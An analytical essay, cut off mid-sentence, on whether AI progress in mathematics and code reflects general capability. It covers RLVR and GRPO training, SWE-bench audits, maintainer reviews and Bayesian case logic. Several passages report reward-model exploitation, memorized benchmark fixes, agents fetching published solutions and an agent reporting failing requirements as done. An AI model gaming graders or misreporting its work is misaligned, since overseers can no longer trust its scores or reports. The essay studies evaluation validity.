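# Whether success in data-rich, automatically checkable domains shows general AI progress

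## How models are trained, and why mathematics and code came first

Large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text how to produce their own, have improved faster at programming and mathematics than at almost any other work. Both fields offer plenty of training material, and a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Some researchers see this progress as a sign of general capability, meaning competence across many domains, including ones for which nobody specially trained the system. (A domain is a field of tasks that draw on similar knowledge and methods, such as programming, law or chess.) Others hold that models have improved where data, automatic checks and spending were concentrated, and that one can infer little from this about other domains.

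The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, splits the disagreement into two questions. The first is where, outside mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems. The second is how much gains in the graded domains transfer, that is, improve performance on kinds of tasks the training did not include. Toner argues that AI can keep advancing rapidly only if automatic grading reaches more domains or transfer is strong. If grading reaches more domains, developers can repeat in each what worked for code, producing a system that is good wherever somebody has built a grader (the program or model that scores an attempt). Strong transfer would make most of that work unnecessary, because training on mathematics and code would also improve performance elsewhere.

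Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the answer to Toner's question about spillover, because much of the evidence for fast progress comes from software. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a widely cited trend in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and running the model on the same tasks. A time horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may take more or less time. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering and related fields, such as machine learning and computer security, so anyone who extends the trend to office work in general assumes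 an answer to Toner's question.

### From predicting text to passing tests

Training starts with predicting text. The developer shows the model a passage, has it assign probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next becomes more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a Python program. Toner classes this as imitation learning, since the procedure pushes the model towards patterns in text written mostly by people. It gives the model great breadth, but the model also tends towards human-level work because it reproduces human work. A model before the further training under study is called a base model.

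Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still learns by imitation, but from a much smaller and better chosen body of text: example answers to questions and instructions that the developer has collected.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well. The difficult part is scoring the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which of several outputs a human labeller would prefer, and used its predictions as the score. A reward model can score a poem or a letter of apology as readily as a sum. However, its scores only estimate human preference, and under long training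 a language model can drift towards answers that exploit errors in the estimate.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned none, and the training objective subtracted a penalty as the model moved away from its starting point. They ran this stage last, after SFT and a round of preference tuning, on roughly 30,000 prompts covering school arithmetic, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. Their smallest model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. Its average over all their tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Adding a reward model's scores to the check gave noisier results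 than using the check alone.

Those gains were small. The Chinese company DeepSeek obtained far larger ones, reported in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company trained its prototype, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without SFT, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. It gave a base model questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded correct final answers in the required format, without grading the reasoning that led to them. For mathematics, a program compared the answer with the known one; for competition code, a compiler ran the model's program against test cases. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. As training went on, its answers grew longer, and it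 began to recheck its steps and try alternative approaches within a single answer.

The check had to be automatic because the training run was so large. It took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. At five minutes per attempt, human graders would have needed some 440,000 hours. DeepSeek later used reward models when it developed the prototype into the general-purpose DeepSeek-R1. However, it used the preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it found that more steps could lead the model to exploit them. Over that stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges the quality of open-ended answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. The AIME score hardly changed, though Guo and colleagues note that most of the reasoning training had already taken place in earlier stages.

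By December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the standard new stage of training. He did so in a review of the year, which the programmer Simon Willison excerpts on his blog.

### How a group of attempts turns into a training signal

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, shows in a few lines of arithmetic what such training can and cannot do. The model attempts the same question several times. The grader scores every attempt, and the algorithm compares each score with those of the rest of the group:

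weight of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and that 2 of them pass. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the two passing attempts more probable and those of the six failing attempts less probable, in proportion to the weights, while a cap limits how far one update can go. (Conventions for the standard deviation vary, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 inside the square root would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

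With pass-or-fail rewards, the weights depend only on the share of attempts that pass, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) expresses them in terms of that share. For groups of 8, the weights are as follows.

| Attempts that pass | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Weight of a pass | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
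| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A rare success counts for a great deal, and so does a rare failure. The top and bottom rows are the important ones. If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, the weights are zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all 8 pass. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so programmers put a small floor under the standard deviation.)

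So a model must already succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem once in 100 tries, a group of 16 attempts, the size that DeepSeek used, contains at least one pass about 15% of the time, and the model can learn, though slowly. At one success in 10,000 tries, only about one group in 600 contains a pass, and the developer still pays to run the others. DeepSeek's base model avoided this problem on contest mathematics because it already scored 15.6% on AIME before reinforcement learning began. Partial credit would help with harder problems, but *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists partial credit that a program can verify as an open gap. Training also applies one weight to the whole attempt, so a lucky guess at the end of a muddled argument is reinforced as much as a sound proof with the same answer.

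### Data and checks are separate advantages

Language models' early successes in training come mostly from what they learned from text. It therefore matters that programming and mathematics have both plentiful text and results that can be checked automatically, since a domain can have one without the other.

The web and libraries hold more good prose than good code, and models learned early to write fluently by imitating it. But no program can judge whether a short story is good. Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which dependable rewards are hard to construct, so for writing they used examples that people had annotated and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

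Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go without any records of human games, by playing against itself with only the rules to determine who won. Self-play also avoids the problem of every attempt in a group failing, because one side wins each game however badly both play. As Toner points out, nothing in the procedure limited AlphaZero to human level. It kept improving against itself and became far better than the best human players.

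Programming and mathematics are favourable domains because they combine abundant data with outputs that a program can easily check without human judgement. Public repositories hold a vast quantity of code, much of it with tests, and mathematics has textbooks, contest archives and formal proof checkers. But some tasks within these domains have only one of the two advantages. In October 2025 Karpathy complained that coding agents had been of little use on nanochat, a compact language model project that he had written in an unusual style. In an interview that Willison excerpts, he said the agents did well on code that occurs often on the internet but kept misreading his code as the more typical kind. A compiler was available for both kinds of code, but nanochat had little precedent. His complaint about the agents was soon out of date, as he wrote in February 2026 that they had basically begun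 to work in December.

Some questions have definite answers that are hard to check, so Toner rejects the description of models as doing well wherever an answer is definitely right or wrong. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but a chemist has to run the experiment to find it. A poem that must meet a list of formal constraints has no single right version, but a program can check the constraints instantly. Lambert and colleagues trained on tasks of this kind, with a checking function for each type of constraint. A commentary from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes how the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found some large errors and many subtle ones that nobody else would have noticed. The facts of his life are definite, but a grader would have to contact him to verify them.

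### Three conditions for practice

In a passage from November 2025 that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy says that for a model to practise in an environment, the environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt. A programming puzzle meets all three conditions. By contrast, a company that reorganises its sales department gets one attempt, waits a year for the outcome, and even then cannot tell how much of it the reorganisation caused.

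Efficiency is the least obvious condition, and DeepSeek's results illustrate it. Software engineering, the repair and extension of large existing programs, can be checked in much the same way as contest code, though tests can pass faulty work. But the tests for a large program take a long time to run, which would have slowed the whole training process, so Guo and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning to such tasks at scale. As a result, DeepSeek-R1 did not improve greatly on its predecessor in software engineering benchmarks, while its contest scores rose sharply. Developers have since put much effort into faster and more varied training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and graders, and now buy many of them from outside suppliers.

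In *Verifiability* (2025), Karpathy attributes the uneven, or "jagged", abilities of current models to differences in how easily tasks can be verified. He expects rapid progress on tasks that a program can verify, possibly beyond the level of the best experts. He says progress is slower in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense. He thinks developers have to rely on imitation for these tasks, or hope that skills generalise to them.

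The pattern fits Karpathy's claim, but code has other advantages besides being checkable. Toner mentions that step-by-step thinking helps in mathematics and code, success there impresses people, coding tools earn money, and AI companies are full of programmers. In April 2026, in remarks that Willison quotes, Karpathy gave two reasons for the dramatic progress of coding agents. Programs can verify the rewards used in training, for example with unit tests, and business customers value coding skills, so the largest part of the developers' teams works on them. Outsiders can't easily separate these explanations, since both predict rapid progress in code. Easily checkable tasks with no market would be a better test of Karpathy's claim. Toner's constrained poems are an example, but developers seem to have shown little interest in them.

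Developers are trying to grade more kinds of task automatically. Toner describes the main approach, which is to use a language model as the judge. This can work because judging is often easier than doing; a person who cannot design a logo can still tell a professional one from an amateur's. Developers have to check, for each kind of task, whether the model's verdicts match real quality. In the spring of 2026, The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* recalled rumours from the previous summer that OpenAI had a universal verifier, which would make reinforcement learning work in every domain. It reported that nothing concrete had appeared.

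Toner's own guess lies between the two extremes. She expects automatic grading to reach some further domains, though only a small proportion of what people want from AI. She also expects the resulting models to generalise well enough that a small set of hand-picked examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands, will be enough in many other domains. She leaves open how broad each of those domains would be. The remaining work is manageable if one set of examples can teach a model to be a personal assistant, but developers face a very long list if booking a flight, scheduling a meeting and summarising the day each need their own training.

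### The size of the gains by 2026

In a case from March 2026, Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online retail company Shopify, set a coding agent to work on Liquid, an open-source program for filling in web page templates that hundreds of people had tuned over twenty years. The agent had a script that measured speed and a suite of 974 unit tests that showed whether anything had broken. Willison reports that after around 120 automated experiments, Liquid read and rendered templates 53% faster. He considers the test suite essential to the result, so the case is strong evidence for what agents can do in well-tested code but a poor guide to projects without tests.

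In mathematics, contest problems are no longer difficult for the best systems. *AI in math*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, summarises a May 2026 newsletter that advised the makers of reasoning benchmarks to give up at least one of four properties: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts outperforming AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 significant open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each problem within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check a proof, so grading is still automatic even where no human knows the answer.

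Mathematicians have taken up AI tools quickly. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of that rise may be due to mathematicians disclosing their use of AI more often, since four months is a short time for the research itself to change so much.

Models do not always advance equally in the two favourable domains, mathematics and code. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general capability index and computes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics index and 166 on the general one, but its 164 on software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In most generations, Anthropic's models have scored higher on software engineering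 than on the general index, and they have tended to score lower on mathematics than on the general index.

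## What automatic tests leave out in programming

High scores in programming can be evidence of general capability only if they are evidence of competence at programming. Programmers have to write code that does what somebody asked for and that other people can maintain. Requests are usually incomplete, so programmers have to get the missing details from colleagues. They also have to fit their changes together with everyone else's, and somebody has to decide what is worth building. An automatic test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It can show little more than that the code does what the test's writer had in mind.

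Much of the evidence for progress comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. In these projects, users report faults or missing features in issues, and contributors submit code changes in pull requests. Maintainers, who are responsible for the project, review each pull request and decide whether to merge it into the main program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix. To get credit, it must pass every test in two hidden sets: tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and tests that already passed and should still pass. In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. Those 500 form SWE-bench Verified, which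 became the standard measure of coding agents.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the original SWE-bench tasks, and that by late 2025 the top agents solved more than 70% of the Verified set. It calls SWE-bench the most direct evidence of agents' capability and uses it to argue that they can replace human reviewers. But that argument holds only if passing the tests is a good substitute for passing review, and METR has checked whether it is.

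### Code that maintainers would merge

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Five models wrote the code, the oldest a Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each pull request, and asked them to accept it or request changes as they normally would.

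Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' pass rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points before it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

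Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue, which are failures the tests are meant to catch. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half of the grader's, so maintainers' objections to minor details do not explain the result.

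The difference looks larger when METR converts it into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range, but METR considers the large gap between them robust.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the complaints. The review was also artificial in that the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, the issues were old, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes. METR told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that contributors supply new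 tests, which favoured the models. Several newer versions of models have been released since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In judging progress, the trend matters more than the level. If tests always overstated the time horizon by a factor of about six, the true horizon would lag by fewer than three doublings and grow just as fast. METR did find that the maintainers' pass rate rose more slowly than the grader's, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. The gap shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, and for scikit-learn the maintainers' pass rate rose faster than the grader's. The study is good evidence that test scores exaggerate how useful an agent's unreviewed work is, but weak evidence that they exaggerate the rate of progress.

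In METR's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which SWE-bench's tests do not measure. This is some evidence that progress in coding reflects broader progress, but the data cannot show whether the improvement came from transfer or from training aimed at quality.

### Tests that reject correct work and reward memory

METR assumed that any code change that failed the tests was bad. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified gives reasons to doubt this for the hardest tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. In 59.4% of these tasks, they found faults in the tests or the description serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible.

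The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one particular implementation. For a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the bug described and failed on the other two.

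OpenAI's percentages apply to tasks that a strong model kept failing. They amount to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. In a small check of its own, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid change in only one of 27 issues. The two findings are compatible because METR's sample was neither random nor selected for difficulty, and because a model can write bad code for a task whose tests are also bad. Faulty tasks matter more as models improve because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

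A model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the original fix. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, is hard to avoid because the projects are public and AI developers train on public code. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. For one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

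OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number. So a model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, saying that gains increasingly reflected models' exposure to it during training.

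The audit does not fully support that conclusion. The examples prove that models remember some of the tasks, but they do not show how much memory raises the scores. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the benchmark, because Anthropic's models, as METR mentions, had led on it for most of its history. Still, the examples include OpenAI's own models, and readers can compare the recalled code with the published fixes.

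OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, whose makers had tried to prevent both problems. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes taking the public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and having people write out the requirements for each task. The best models solved around 23% of the public tasks at first and 80.3% eight months later.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Over-strict tests and missing requirements were again among the main faults, but some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

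If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken one scores 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore includes at least ten points from broken tasks, whether through lax tests, good guesses or memorization. However, OpenAI found contamination much rarer than in the Verified set, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

Agents with internet access can also look up the answer. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* tests whether agents can write good tests for existing programs. Scale Labs had to change the tasks in July 2026 after newer models began to fetch the programs' published fixes.

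Testing agents on private code is one way to avoid contamination. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, used 65 tasks built from changes that the company's engineers had merged, almost all in a codebase of 43 million lines. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts. No model could have learned those fixes from public repositories, so memory cannot be the main source of agents' skill at this kind of task. However, hidden tests graded the code, so nobody checked whether the engineers would have merged it, and the winning harness (the software that gives a model its tools) was Snowflake's own. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with a best resolution rate of 38.8% on code licensed from other companies, but it has only ten tasks.

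### Requirements that colleagues hold

All these benchmarks give the agent a description of what to build. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to find out much of this itself. It places agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each with their own responsibilities and limited knowledge, and gives the agents 101 assignments in 101 real code repositories. The agent starts with a brief handoff note. It has to collect the remaining requirements from colleagues and workplace records, settle contradictions, write the code and report what it has done.

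The assignments described in KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, are far larger than those in METR's study. The article reports that the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, while the human fixes in METR's study changed about 17. It also reports that the agent has eight hours and that about six colleagues hold the decisive requirements.

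The two best of the eleven models tested, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7, and no other model completed more than one.

Lei et al. traced how Opus 5.5 lost requirements. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that its colleagues held. According to KIberblick, it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Of the failed tests that the researchers could match to a requirement, 56% concerned one that the agent knew but had not implemented properly. Of the 826 requirements it reported as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests.

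The scoring could explain most of the gap between 63% and 8%, because an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. Suppose that each assignment consisted of *n* independent parts and that the agent got each part right with probability 0.63. It would then complete 0.63ⁿ of its assignments, which is about 10% for five parts and 6% for six. A change of 3,000 lines could easily have that many parts. On these assumptions, the low completion rate adds little information beyond the 63%.

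Lei and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, and its share of passed tests rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79%. The simple model, with five or six independent parts, predicts that completed assignments would rise from 8 to about 28, but they stayed at 8. A similar average can come with more completions. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a test by the payments company Stripe in which agents averaged 78.1% and passed every required check in 29.4% of runs.

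Most of the unfinished assignments therefore seem to contain at least one part that the agent cannot do even with full instructions, or a test that a good solution would fail. A single over-strict test could keep an assignment incomplete however good the agent was, and this could happen often if such tests are anywhere near as common in SWE-CoWork as OpenAI found them to be in SWE-bench Pro. The partial score is the safer guide, and it also shows a real shortfall, since about a fifth of the tests failed even when the agent had full written instructions.

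The simulation adds some uncertainty because a language model plays all the colleagues, while real ones might volunteer a forgotten requirement or take days to answer. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, also classified the agents' behaviour for the detailed analysis.

Agents also have trouble coordinating with each other. *CooperBench* (January 2026) gave pairs of agents more than 600 tasks in which each had to add a different feature to the same program, and the features could conflict. On average, their success rate was 30% lower than when one agent did both jobs. These results predate the current models.

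### From more code to more software

If agents were as useful as their test scores suggest, one might expect much more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this increase in the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on a task.

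The gains shrink at every step from writing code to publishing it. The figures below estimate a developer's output with all three generations of tools in use, as a multiple of output without them.

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

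A 180% increase in commits goes with a 30% increase in releases. Part of this gap may come from how output is measured, since seventeen times as many lines of code doesn't amount to seventeen times as much useful work, particularly when maintainers complain that AI-written code is verbose.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Their model of production combines the output of each stage with the human effort that the next stage needs, and its key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In the standard formula for such a process, with AI-assisted output *A*, human effort *H* and equal weights (chosen here for illustration), an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

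output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the supply of code (*A*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1, output is 1. Raising *A* to 2.8 while *H* stays the same raises output to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to no more than 1.26, because people still have to review the code and decide to publish it.

The strongest reason not to take the low release figures as proof that the models are weak is that new code has to wait for reviewers. A human programmer who suddenly wrote three times as much code would face the same delay. Organisations also need time to change how they review and publish software, so the figures could stay low for a while even if the models were excellent.

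The reply is only partly right, because the length of the review queue depends on the quality of the code. If about half of the code that passes the tests is not fit to merge, as METR found for the models of 2024 and 2025, reviewers have to read all of it closely. Demirer and colleagues themselves expect the bottleneck to ease if AI tools write code that needs less review or take over more of the later stages. They cannot tell from their data whether the reviewers are slow or the code needs slow review, because they could measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. They also could not observe the software that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit may lie.

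The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025 in three large marketplaces, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little in a fourth, SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months has not grown in any of the four, and a larger share of them have hardly any users. Either the additional applications are poor, or people need time to discover them. If they are poor, the problem may be the choice of what to build, which none of the benchmarks above tests. But a person presumably made that choice in most cases, so their low use is weak evidence about whether a model would choose better.

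## What success and failure in a favourable domain can show

Even if maintainers merged all code that passed the tests, and agents were as good at programming as their best scores suggest, this would not show that the agents would be good at law or management. High programming scores are evidence of general progress only to the extent that they would have been less likely without such progress.

Philosophers of science call this principle the law of likelihood. In the notation of *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a blog post that attacks the principle, data *x* support hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₀ if and only if

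Pr(*x*; H₁) > Pr(*x*; H₀)

where each side is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. On many accounts, the ratio of the two probabilities also measures how strong the support is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a blood test for HIV that is positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. A positive result is about 20 times as likely if the patient is infected, so it is strong evidence of infection. But the probability that the patient is infected also depends on the prior probability, which is how likely infection was before the test. In a group where 10% of people have the virus, a positive result raises the probability to 69%. Where one person in a thousand has it, a positive result raises the probability to only 2%, because most positive results there are false alarms.

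If a test came out positive for 99% of infected people and 94% of everyone else, it would rarely miss an infection, but a doctor would learn almost nothing from a positive result. Similarly, AI may be almost as likely to succeed in programming without general progress as with it, in which case its success would be weak evidence of such progress.

### Three rival hypotheses

Hypothesis G is that progress is general, meaning that training improves a broad ability and gains in programming go along with gains in most other work. Hypothesis B is that developers build competence domain by domain, so each domain improves about as much as its data, graders and budget allow. Hypothesis W is that the methods are weak, and current training can't produce dependable competence even where conditions are best. G and B can also be stated statistically, in terms of whether one underlying factor explains models'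 scores across many benchmarks. The truth may well lie between G and B, but treating them as separate keeps the arithmetic simple.

These numbers are illustrative. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third. The chance of success in programming is 0.95 under G, 0.85 under B and 0.20 under W. B's figure is nearly as high as G's because programming has plentiful data, automatic checks and paying customers. Karpathy's argument about verifiability, which Willison reproduces, also supports a high figure for B, because the argument does not depend on the model being good at anything else.

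Bayes's theorem gives the new probabilities. For each hypothesis, one multiplies the starting probability by the chance of the result, then divides by the total for all three. The equal starting probabilities cancel, so for G after a success:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.20) = 0.475

| Hypothesis | Chance of success in programming | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
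| G: progress is general | 0.95 | 47.5% | 5% |
| B: competence is bought domain by domain | 0.85 | 42.5% | 15% |
| W: the methods are weak | 0.20 | 10% | 80% |

Success lowers the probability of W from 33% to 10% but barely changes the odds between G and B, which move from 1:1 to about 1.1:1. Failure would count against both G and B and leave W much more probable than either. Coding progress is therefore a good argument against the view that the methods are weak, but it is poor proof of general ability.

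A different test can separate G from B. It uses a domain that no developer has trained the model for and where no program can check the work, perhaps planning a museum exhibition. Suppose the chance of success there is 0.60 under G, 0.10 under B and 0.05 under W, and the prior probabilities are those that hold after success in programming.

| Hypothesis | Chance of success in the untrained domain | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
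|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.60 | 85.7% | 28.5% |
| B | 0.10 | 12.8% | 57.3% |
| W | 0.05 | 1.5% | 14.2% |

Under G, success is less likely here than in programming, but it is much stronger evidence for G because it is six times as likely under G as under B. For programming, that ratio was only 1.1.

The result depends most on the figure of 0.10 for B, which is reasonable only if the system has not been trained on the domain. Suppose a developer has quietly bought example plans from museum curators, and this raises B's chance of success to 0.40. The test would then be much less informative, because success would raise G to only 62% and failure would lower it to only 35%.

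The result also depends on the starting probabilities. A sceptic who begins with 15% on G, 70% on B and 15% on W reaches 58% on G after both successes, while someone who begins with equal probabilities reaches 86%. Both become much more confident in G, but they still disagree about how likely it is.

Exact figures for hypotheses like these are hard to defend. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* objects that users of the law tend to restrict it to simple statistical hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to each possible result. G and B don't assign such probabilities. People can also disagree about the chances, and if they disagree widely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two scientists can take the same result as strong support for opposite theories. However, the encyclopedia allows that vague likelihoods can still be good enough for an objective comparison.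 One can be confident that success in programming is about equally likely under G and B without knowing whether the chance is 0.85 or 0.7.

The encyclopedia also points out that it is easy to invent a hypothesis that makes any given evidence certain. B's defenders can do this by saying, after every new success, that the developer must have paid for training in that domain. G's defenders can likewise say after every failure that it is too early to tell. To be testable, B needs a list, made in advance, of the domains where training took place, and G needs dates by which success should come.

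### Most likely and least likely cases

Political scientists have long had to learn from very few cases, because there have been few revolutions and great-power wars. In 1975 Harry Eckstein argued that some "crucial" cases can test a theory far better than others. Levy, in *Case Studies Types Designs and Logics of Inference*, explains the idea in Bayesian terms. A most likely case is one where the theory ought to hold if it holds anywhere, so failure there seriously weakens the theory. In a least likely case, conditions are against the theory, so success strongly supports it. Levy calls reasoning from a least likely case the "Sinatra inference", after the song that says whoever can make it in New York can make it anywhere. Success in a most likely case, or failure in a least likely one, should change confidence in the theory only a little.

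Programming is a most likely case for AI, and the first table shows the asymmetry that Levy describes. Failure would have raised W from 33% to 80%, while success raised G only from 33% to 47.5%.

Levy adds that a case is most useful when the leading rival theory makes the opposite prediction. His example is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. The threat of nuclear war made the crisis a most likely case for the theory that a government acts as a single rational decision-maker, and a least likely case for theories about organisational routine and bargaining between officials. Much of the evidence contradicted the first theory and fitted the others, so scholars became more confident that routine and bargaining mattered generally. Signs of bargaining in a budget dispute would have been less informative, because people already expect bargaining there.

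G and B both make success in programming likely, so this success does little to help us choose between them, much like bargaining in a budget dispute. The untrained domain is closer to the missile crisis, because success there would better distinguish the two hypotheses. Some benchmark designers have tried to create untrained domains artificially. ARC-AGI, for example, is a set of puzzles meant to be new to every system that attempts them.

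It is tempting to conclude that the hardest tests are the best, but difficulty alone isn't enough. McKeown (2016), in *Article Review 56*, writes Bayes's rule in a form that makes this clear:

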